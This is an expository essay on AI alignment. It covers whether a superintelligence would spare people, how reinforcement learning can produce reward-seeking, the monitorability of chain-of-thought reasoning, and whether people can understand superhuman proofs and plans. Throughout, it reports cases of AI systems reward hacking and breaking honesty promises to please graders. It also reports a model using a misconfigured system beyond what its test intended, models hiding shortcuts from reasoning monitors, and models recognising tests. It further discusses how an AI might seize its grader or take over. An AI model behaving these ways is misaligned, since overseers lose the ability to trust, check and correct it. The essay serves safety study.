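Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI that captured the Sun's energy and was willing to give people a billionth of it could leave Earth its sunlight, but an AI willing to give only a trillionth could not. The second AI could still keep people alive in other ways, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts and a trillionth of the Sun's output is several hundred times that.

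Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence might not leave the Earth its sunlight even if it would lose very little by doing so. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. This is a good answer to people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. It doesn't refute Christiano, who thinks the AI might care about humans very slightly, and so be willing to give up that share. Yudkowsky himself says the analogy depends almost entirely on the phrase "if he wanted to". The two men disagree about how likely an AI is to care at all, and showing how little sunlight it would give up doesn't resolve that disagreement.

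Nate Soares objected more directly to Christiano that there are many ways to care about what a weaker creature wants, and that most of them might be bad for the creature. An AI could grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to choose well, or it could keep improving them until they were no longer recognisable. It is not even obvious what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean. Christiano answered that ordinary decency covers most of this, because it includes trying something else if the creatures you are helping hate your help. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with the wrong goals might keep people alive and reshape them to its own taste.

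Sparing people would also use a small share of an AI's resources only if it already had the Sun's energy. Early on, everything it owned might be on Earth, where it would have to compete with people for land and power. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and worried particularly about rapid industrialisation and conflict.

### Does a capable system have to be a relentless maximiser?

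An AI would not take the last half acre unless it was the sort of system that pursues every advantage. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that capable systems have to be like that. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.)

A utility maximiser always does whatever scores highest on some fixed measure, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. But nothing in the physical world maximises perfectly, and Grace thinks a system could be very useful without coming close. She describes a range of thermostats. The simplest turns the heating on and off, and a cleverer one also controls the windows. The most extreme would buy research, influence the culture and build a vast mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

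Grace expects many buyers to prefer something well short of the mining empire. For example, a system could tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of simple rules, without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. Employers also often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

A system's goals may also be short-term. If you want to win the timed chess game in front of you, you have no reason to start saving for better chess lessons. Taking over the world is also difficult and expensive. Grace says that she wants good romance and that controlling the universe would probably help, but she has never found it worth trying. She imagines superintelligent systems that try to increase Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. People end up buying a huge amount from Amazon, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy.

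She adds that the usual argument for catastrophe would apply almost equally well to corporations. They can do things no individual can, they seek power and their goals differ from most people's, yet they haven't destroyed the world. But corporations are made of people who can refuse to go along, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

Yudkowsky, like his colleagues at MIRI, expects competition to produce systems that are more driven. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Many people would stop working once they had a million dollars, but some, like Elon Musk, keep going. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working one to save itself effort.

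Yudkowsky's main example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that would print the text. He argues that training a model to solve hard problems also trains it to keep going when a problem looks impossible.

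The test does show persistence, but at a task that people had set, and a system could persist at such a task without having goals beyond it. Grace's case has weakened in another way since 2022. She thought demand might stay mostly with systems like DALL-E, which turns a description into a picture and doesn't try to achieve anything in the world. Salib and Goldstein describe how the leading AI companies are now all pursuing systems that can plan and act over long periods. Even in 2022, Grace considered the danger a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

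### Lives, preferences and explanations

Secure property rights protect preferences most firmly, because an owner can refuse an offer for any reason or none. They protect the lives of people who own enough to live on, or whose work is worth more than what it costs to keep them alive. But these rights last only as long as someone can enforce them against the AI.

Slight concern could be enough for an AI to save everyone's life, since doing so would take very few of its resources. It would protect people's preferences much less, because the AI could keep people healthy and comfortable, as a good zoo keeps its animals, and still make all the important decisions itself. Moral reasoning might protect both lives and preferences if the AI concluded that people have a right to run their own affairs, but it might also protect neither. An AI with limited ambitions would probably leave most people alive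 and let humans make most decisions, except where people got in the way of its task.

Trade, moral reasoning and slight concern give the AI little reason to explain itself, since it could respect people's preferences without doing so. But an ethical AI would explain its plans if it thought it owed people an explanation.

The market may offer more protection. Grace expects people to distrust AI systems whose values they can't check, and to give important jobs to people using simpler tools unless the AI is much better. That would give developers a reason to build systems people can check, though a weaker one as the AI's advantage grows.

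Legal rights for AI systems could come with a duty to be transparent. Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring the systems to record what they use computing power for, cooperate with monitoring and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They would also deny AI a general right to privacy, because two sides that can't judge each other's strength find it harder to compromise. A selfish AI might accept such rules to keep its property and avoid a damaging war. But if it was close to being able to win that war with little damage to itself, it would have a strong reason to hide that.

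## Can training make AI systems care about what people want and can follow?

Developers train an AI system by scoring what it does, and they hope that a system that scores well will also have good goals. Their chance of making a superintelligence care at all about people therefore depends on what a system can learn from scores.

### What training rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes the stages that follow. The model is trained on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. It attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a simple program.

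OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern for training from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to predict their choices. If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the standard formula is

$$P(\text{people prefer } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

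For mathematics and programming, developers now often use a program to check the answer or test the code. Lambert thinks that, on balance, reinforcement learning now takes more computing power than the original training on text. Beam, a model from Reflection AI, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks.

All these scores depend on what the model does, and different motives can lead to the same action. Suppose two waiters are kind to customers, one because he likes them and the other because he knows the manager is watching. If the manager is always there and judges kindness correctly, she will give both the same marks.

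A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and acts on that. People often confuse this with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026) separates the two with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers faking its way past a test but does the work properly because it expects the grader would catch it.

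OpenAI has published a transcript in which a model was told not to use code but considered using some anyway to get a more accurate answer. It then worked out that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to obey.

### Why varied training may favour pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning strengthens things a model already does at least occasionally, if they score better than its other attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict the outcome. How common a behaviour becomes depends on how common it was at the start and how much extra reward it earns. The equation for the average reward $R$ is

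$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of scores within a group of attempts and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. If every attempt gets the same score, there is nothing to select and learning stops. Reflection AI's researchers fitted the constant on one training run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79.

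Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

A toy example shows why. Suppose a model has a narrow habit that helps with only one kind of task, and that the odds of its using this habit there are 1 to 100. It also has a general strategy, working out what the grader checks, with odds of only 1 to 10,000. Each round of training doubles the odds of whatever helped in that round. After twenty rounds, the odds against the model's old behaviour are:

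| | Twenty rounds on one kind of task | One round on each of twenty kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | about 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 50 |
| Working out what the grader checks | about 100 to 1 | about 100 to 1 |

The narrow habit stays ahead when training covers one kind of task, but with twenty kinds, each narrow habit gets only one round of practice while the general strategy gets twenty. *Physics of RL* presents a more careful toy model with a similar result, in which enough extra variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rarer.

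But working out what the user wants is just as general a strategy as working out what the grader will reward. When the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, both strategies get the same score, so training doesn't favor either. If the grader is wrong on, say, 2% of tasks, a model that aims for high grades has an advantage on those tasks, and that small advantage can add up over millions of attempts.

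Models may begin reinforcement learning much more inclined to show regard for users than to follow other strategies, because they have already learned from human writing and examples of helpful answers. The argument about variety therefore doesn't settle which strategy training will produce, but it does give developers a reason to worry about inaccurate graders and about what their models are like before this stage begins.

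Developers can also make mistakes less harmful. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to defy instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers can use inoculation prompting.

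### Whom is the model trying to please?

A model's good behaviour doesn't reveal its motive, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. Here "believed" means only that the models acted as if something were true. If a model behaves well because the grader rewards it, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour.

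They used an AI model to write thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers about a harmless matter of programming style. In one collection, the grader preferred one way of building a list and users preferred another. A second collection reversed the two preferences. Højmark and colleagues then trained one copy of the same model on each collection and gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. Their basic measure was

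$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

where $R$ is how often the model used the style in question. A positive result means that the model sided with the grader.

The researchers had to set two authorities against each other because a simpler version of the method had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a certain style after reading that European Union law required it, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. The researchers tested the two-sided version on three models, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

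Højmark and colleagues then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Across fourteen programming evaluations, later versions tended to side more with the grader. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed comparatively little.

They also tested something more serious than style. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set reversed this. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

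| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version, but multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Further training had made its honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well, rather than making it dishonest in general.

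Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to reward-hack shifted by 86 points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence that it usually does. The o3 versions had not been through the safety training that companies normally add before release, and the tests covered only programming. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The difference might come from the amount of training, the tasks or the model itself.

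### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives overseers a second way to look for bad motives. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses two tests of whether a person could oversee a model by reading this text. The text must be legible, meaning a person can follow it, and it must have coverage, meaning it includes all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. Text can pass both tests and still misrepresent how the model made its decision.

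Oversight also requires a person or another model to notice the problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. A monitor can fail to do this if it is weak or colludes with the model it is watching. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 77% of the time.

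Training can accidentally damage a model's visible reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and played no part in any released model. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

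Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently, without mentioning them in its written reasoning. If 26% more signs meant 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had improved. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

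A model's reasoning may become less revealing even if developers don't train on it directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model may use many of the same weights to write its reasoning and its final answer. Training it to write answers that look good can therefore make its reasoning look good too. Even developers who read the reasoning only to find and fix faulty training tasks may, over several rounds, select models whose reasoning doesn't reveal their misbehavior.

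Another cause is a common technique that penalises a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a model trained with this penalty learned to cheat while writing as if it were solving the problem. Perhaps writing like an honest problem-solver was the easiest way to stay close to its earlier behaviour.

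A model may also stop needing to write its reasoning down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. This is harder to avoid than a misplaced penalty, because developers want better pretraining for other reasons.

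In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading their written reasoning. The institute's earlier *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. It covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after something goes wrong, and written reasoning can help with all three.

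One alternative is to look for signs of hidden reasoning in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, which used this kind of monitoring. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal pattern associated with graders. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the pattern was helping it to score well.

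### Training for explanations people can check

Developers could reward a model for explaining itself. In the earlier example with two plans, this would mean trying to raise $u$, the value the system places on people understanding what it does.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this with school mathematics problems. A large model wrote solutions and a smaller one learned to check them. The large model had to convince the checker, sometimes with a correct solution and sometimes with a wrong one. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the solutions meant to be correct, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training.

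The model trained with this method solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, although training only for correct answers made the solutions harder for people to check. People also got worse at judging the deliberately wrong solutions, because the model had become better at deceiving them.

A less accurate model can still be the better choice if people catch some of its mistakes. Suppose an opaque model is right 95% of the time and one that explains itself is right 92% of the time. If reviewers find and correct half of the second model's errors, the final answers are right 96% of the time. That advantage disappears if reviewers can't understand the explanations. It is also unclear whether people could follow superhuman ideas at all.

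Grading explanations also brings back the problem of the two waiters. A model might explain itself clearly because it wants people to understand, or because clear explanations score well. If the grader can't tell a sound explanation from one that is merely persuasive, a reward-seeking model has reason to give whichever is easier to produce.

### Would good behaviour outlast supervision?

Optimists can point out that current models mostly do what people ask. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Cheating also doesn't always lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In the experiments where open models produced misleading reasoning, the models consistently reward hacked but seriously misbehaved in only some tests.

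Developers can also train for good character directly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the models improved on a broad range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien repeated this with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). After only 100 training steps, the model behaved better in subjects that the training hadn't covered, and it was harder to talk into playing a harmful character. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because those had less room to improve or needed better training data.

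If regard for people spreads this easily from one subject to another, it might also last as systems become more capable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* is also somewhat encouraging. It reports that changing the reward reduced misbehaviour about as much as its equations predicted, though this applies only to misbehaviour the grader can detect.

The pessimists' reply is that a reward-seeking model would also behave well under supervision. By Bayes' rule,

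$$\frac{P(\text{cares}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{seeks reward}\mid\text{good})} = \frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{cares})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{seeks reward})}\times\frac{P(\text{cares})}{P(\text{seeks reward})}$$

where "good" stands for good behaviour in a test. If a caring model would pass 99% of the time and a reward-seeking one would too, a pass does nothing to separate them. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so after a thousand such passes.

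Safety training might not stop a model from seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour could just teach it what graders reward in that situation. Its score would improve, but it would still be aiming for a high score.

Without supervisors, such a model's behavior would depend on why it had wanted their approval. If it wanted approval for its own sake, it might try to take control of the grader and give itself high marks. If it wanted approval only to keep people from modifying it, it would have no reason to keep pleasing them once they could no longer modify it. It might also carry on much as before out of habit. A system that cared about people would have a reason to keep treating them well even if it had all the power.

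Training can make models behave as if they cared about people, and the results on truthfulness and other good traits suggest that it can do more than teach them to pass particular tests. Nobody has shown that this concern for people would last in a system that no longer needed its supervisors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

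A more direct test would be to convince a model that nobody could supervise it any longer and then observe what it did. But capable models often recognise tests. When Højmark and colleagues openly told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the grader and the users wanted different things, it treated the conflict as a test in one example and sided with the users. One way to avoid this is to plant false beliefs in the model through fake documents. Using that method on a superintelligence would require people to deceive a system that is much better than they are at spotting deception.

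## Could people understand the work of a far more capable system?

People would have less need to guess at a system's motives if they could follow its work. But following its work can mean predicting what the system will do, checking that its answer is right, understanding why the answer is right, or knowing the system's goal. A person may be able to do one of these but not the others.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

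The novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a writer can't convincingly portray a character much cleverer than the writer. Yudkowsky applied the idea to chess. Anyone who always knew where the best chess program would move next could play those moves, and would then be as strong as the program. A weaker player therefore can't predict its moves, but can still predict that it will win. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the usual formula for that player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

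$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

so a program should score about 99% against a grandmaster rated 800 points below it.

This prediction depends on knowing the program's goal. If someone has secretly set the program to play a losing move on move 40, its first 39 moves will look as strong as ever, and a spectator who expects the stronger player to win will be wrong.

Chess puzzles show the difference between checking a solution and understanding it. Suppose a beginner looks up the first move of a puzzle that asks for checkmate in two moves. The beginner can go through every possible reply and confirm that checkmate follows each time. But they may still have no idea why the move works, and will find the next puzzle just as hard, whereas someone who understands the idea can use it in a position they have never seen.

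### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Some researchers think people will inevitably fail to understand what advanced AI does. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that such systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions (unexplainability) and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give (incomprehensibility).

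The exact definitions, which he repeats in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), are strict. A decision is unexplainable if no explanation of it is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". It is incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it.

*On Controllability of AI* appeals to the pigeonhole principle, by which ten pigeons can't have a hole each if there are only nine holes. A simple argument of this kind starts from the assumption that a person can take in at most $K$ bits of explanation. The number of different explanations that short is

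$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^K = 2^{K+1} - 1$$

But there are $2^n$ possible systems that take $n$ bits to write down. If $n$ is larger than $K$, there are more systems than explanations, so at least two systems must share an explanation, which can't be a complete account of both.

One person could not read all the weights of a trillion-weight model in a lifetime. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. At one weight per word, reading the model would take about 450 times as long.

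Yampolskiy is right about complete explanations, but hardly any explanation meets that standard. A 100% accurate account of why a footballer passed to the left would have to cover every nerve cell involved, so nobody can give one. Defenders still learn to expect the pass. Similarly, an engineer can show that a bridge will carry a lorry without tracking the atoms in the steel. The defenders' and the engineer's explanations leave out almost everything, but they are useful because they keep what matters to the question.

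His worry is more serious when the system decides what to leave out. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, one of them harmful, and people only have time to read 990. If the ten they miss are random, the harmful step has a 1% chance of being among them, but if the system picks the ten to hide the harm, the chance is 100%. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whom Yampolskiy quotes, has a similar fear that people who can't understand an AI's thoughts can't work out how a conflict between its interests and theirs affects what it does.

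Yampolskiy also suggests that any algorithm takes some minimum level of intelligence to design or to understand. If understanding takes as much intelligence as designing, people will no longer understand AI's work once AI can do things they can't. But understanding seems to take less in at least some cases. Teenagers learn calculus in a year or two, though it took Newton and Leibniz to invent it.

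### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best human chess players could learn ideas that a superhuman system had discovered. The system, AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It therefore found any ideas it shares with human players independently, and it may have found others that nobody has thought of.

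The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that went with its choice of one line of play over another. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and it seemed new compared with human play. For each pattern they kept, they picked prototypes, which are positions that show the idea especially clearly.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve some of these positions, studied the moves AlphaZero chose in them, and attempted new positions that called for the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but could learn.

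The design is good because new positions test whether the players could use an idea as well as remember a move. But the study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also thrown out patterns that the weaker program couldn't learn. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, but it doesn't show how much. The grandmasters were still far weaker than AlphaZero after the lesson.

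AlphaZero was also unusually easy to study. It had no reason to hide anything, the researchers could inspect its network, and everyone knew its goal was to win at chess.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

Mathematics in 2026 has provided a much larger test. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is simple, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer. Proofs can also be easier to check than to find. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes out each step so precisely that a small program called a kernel can confirm that it follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms.

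In August, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. Such a proof appeared about three months later.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people had written in the language's whole history, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge did not publish the version in ordinary mathematical prose. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof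 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as about 60,000 pages.

Mathematicians could be sure of the proof within a day all the same. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on 21 November after making four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
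- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these checkers went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

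Checking the statement required people who understood it. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes what someone typed, but it can't check whether they typed what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes "every positive even number below 2". No such numbers exist, so the claim is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, checking the statement was manageable because it is short and number theorists have studied it for generations.

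So mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true and exactly what it meant, but hardly anyone could say more than that. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Explanations that came later

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the announced proof the next day and a 265-page version the day after. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition and a readable one. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and summarizes it in three sentences.

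Rubinstein (2026) gives the lengths of the Lean versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The reading times below assume ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, with no days off.

| Version | Length | Time to read | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | 16 years | Yes |
| Readable Lean edition | 300,000 lines | 104 days | Yes |
| Compact Lean edition | 76,000 lines | 26 days | Yes |
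| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | | No, it rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| The gist | Three sentences | | No |

Yampolskiy could point out that no version of the proof is both complete and easy to read. But the complete proof became more than two hundred times shorter in five days, so most of its original length was not due to a limit on human understanding. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty, since the readable edition is four times as long as the compact one.

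AI helped with much of this. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude and two other AI systems, which suggests that a system that can produce work beyond human ability may also help people follow it. People also wanted to follow the proof, and *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, published by Plus Maths, reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

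### More proofs than readers

Mathematicians can't give every AI-written proof the attention they gave the Riemann hypothesis. In September, Scientific American reported that an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the result allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so it does not settle whether the equations can blow up without one.

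On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after someone found a sign error. That is 0.4% of the total, but it includes only mistakes found within a day. If ten teams each worked through one manuscript a month, they would need six years to finish the remaining 719.

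Neal McBurnett, a software developer, downloaded and checked all the Lean proofs in the release. He adds, "not that I understood any of them".

Most mathematicians would have needed more than five days after the Navier–Stokes news became public to digest even that one proof. In the same week, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, which Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems but calls solving them only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. People usually had to find a new idea to solve a hard problem, so a solution was good evidence that somebody understood something new. An AI can now provide the solution without anyone gaining that understanding.

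Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections will age badly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades and runs to thousands of pages. He suggests that interpreting an AI's proof may likewise take "a village of mathematicians." The comparison is partly fair, since mathematicians have long relied on results they couldn't check alone. But somebody had to understand each part of the older proof to write it, while an AI's proof can contain parts that no person has understood.

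AI proofs also tend to take different routes from human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which results were cited in AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human proofs. The difference was more likely to appear for propositions with more complex proofs. An unfamiliar route may take longer to follow, but people can understand Euclid's geometry, so this is weak evidence of any permanent barrier.

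The quality of the writing affects how well people can understand a proof, too. Tao complains that AI systems often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. He expects them to improve, but thinks that a proof can also be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or a lemma written with unusual care, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. A proof that makes every step look equally easy may be hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read.

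Some AI proofs are already clear enough for experts. Tao describes a trial called First Proof, in which referees judged the correctness and exposition of AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

### A plan has no proof checker

People have more reason to trust a proof they don't understand than a superintelligence's plan they don't understand, because a proof, unlike a plan, can be formally verified. As Tao observes, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. It doesn't depend on the author's motives either, so the Riemann proof would be correct whatever Claude was aiming at, or almost whatever. The communities that certified it ran the checkers on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

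Now suppose a system proposes to end a region's water shortage by building canals, changing the crops and moving some of the farms. A computer can check that the budget adds up. Whether the plan works also depends on the rain, the farmers and the government upstream, and nobody has a list of axioms for those. The number of steps then becomes a problem. Each step of a valid proof is certain given the ones before it, so a proof can have a million steps and still be sound. If a plan has 1,000 steps that must all work, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of working, the chance that they all do is

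$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

People would also have to state what the plan should achieve. A system could meet a goal that sounds clear, such as "Everyone in the region has enough water," by moving everyone out. Adding "and nobody has to leave" would rule that out but still allow water that costs half a family's income. A statement of human goals would need to be much longer than the one sentence mathematicians had to get right, which they had generations to study. People also disagree about what that statement should include, and they often discover what they want only when they see a plan they dislike.

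Trials can partly replace a proof checker. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a full account of how they work, because they could see that patients lost consciousness and woke up. Trials work when people can repeat them, see any harm soon enough and stop. A region can try new crops on a few farms, but it can't test the flooding of a valley on a small scale. A system may also behave differently if it recognises a trial, as models do when they think a grader is watching.

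Waiting for an explanation also does more harm when people need to act. Mathematicians can spend ten years working out why a theorem is true without hurting anyone. People could refuse to carry out any plan until they understood it, but the shortage would continue while they waited, and others might go ahead without understanding the plan.

AI may improve fastest in areas where results are easy to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. If he is right, people could have a system that is superhuman at proofs and at building its successors, but no dependable way to tell whether its plans are good for them. They would then have to rely on knowing its goals from its written reasoning, internal activity or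 past behavior.

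## How could AI research done by AI produce a fast takeoff?

Researchers can test much of their work on AI, for example by changing how a model is trained and measuring whether it gets better. I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow, because improvements could become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

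The feedback loop has four steps:

1. AI systems think of changes to the way a company builds AI, and run experiments to test them.
2. Some changes work, so the company gets a better system from the same chips, or an equally good one from fewer chips.
3. The company puts the improved system to work on research.
4. That system gets more research done than its predecessor did, and the loop starts again.

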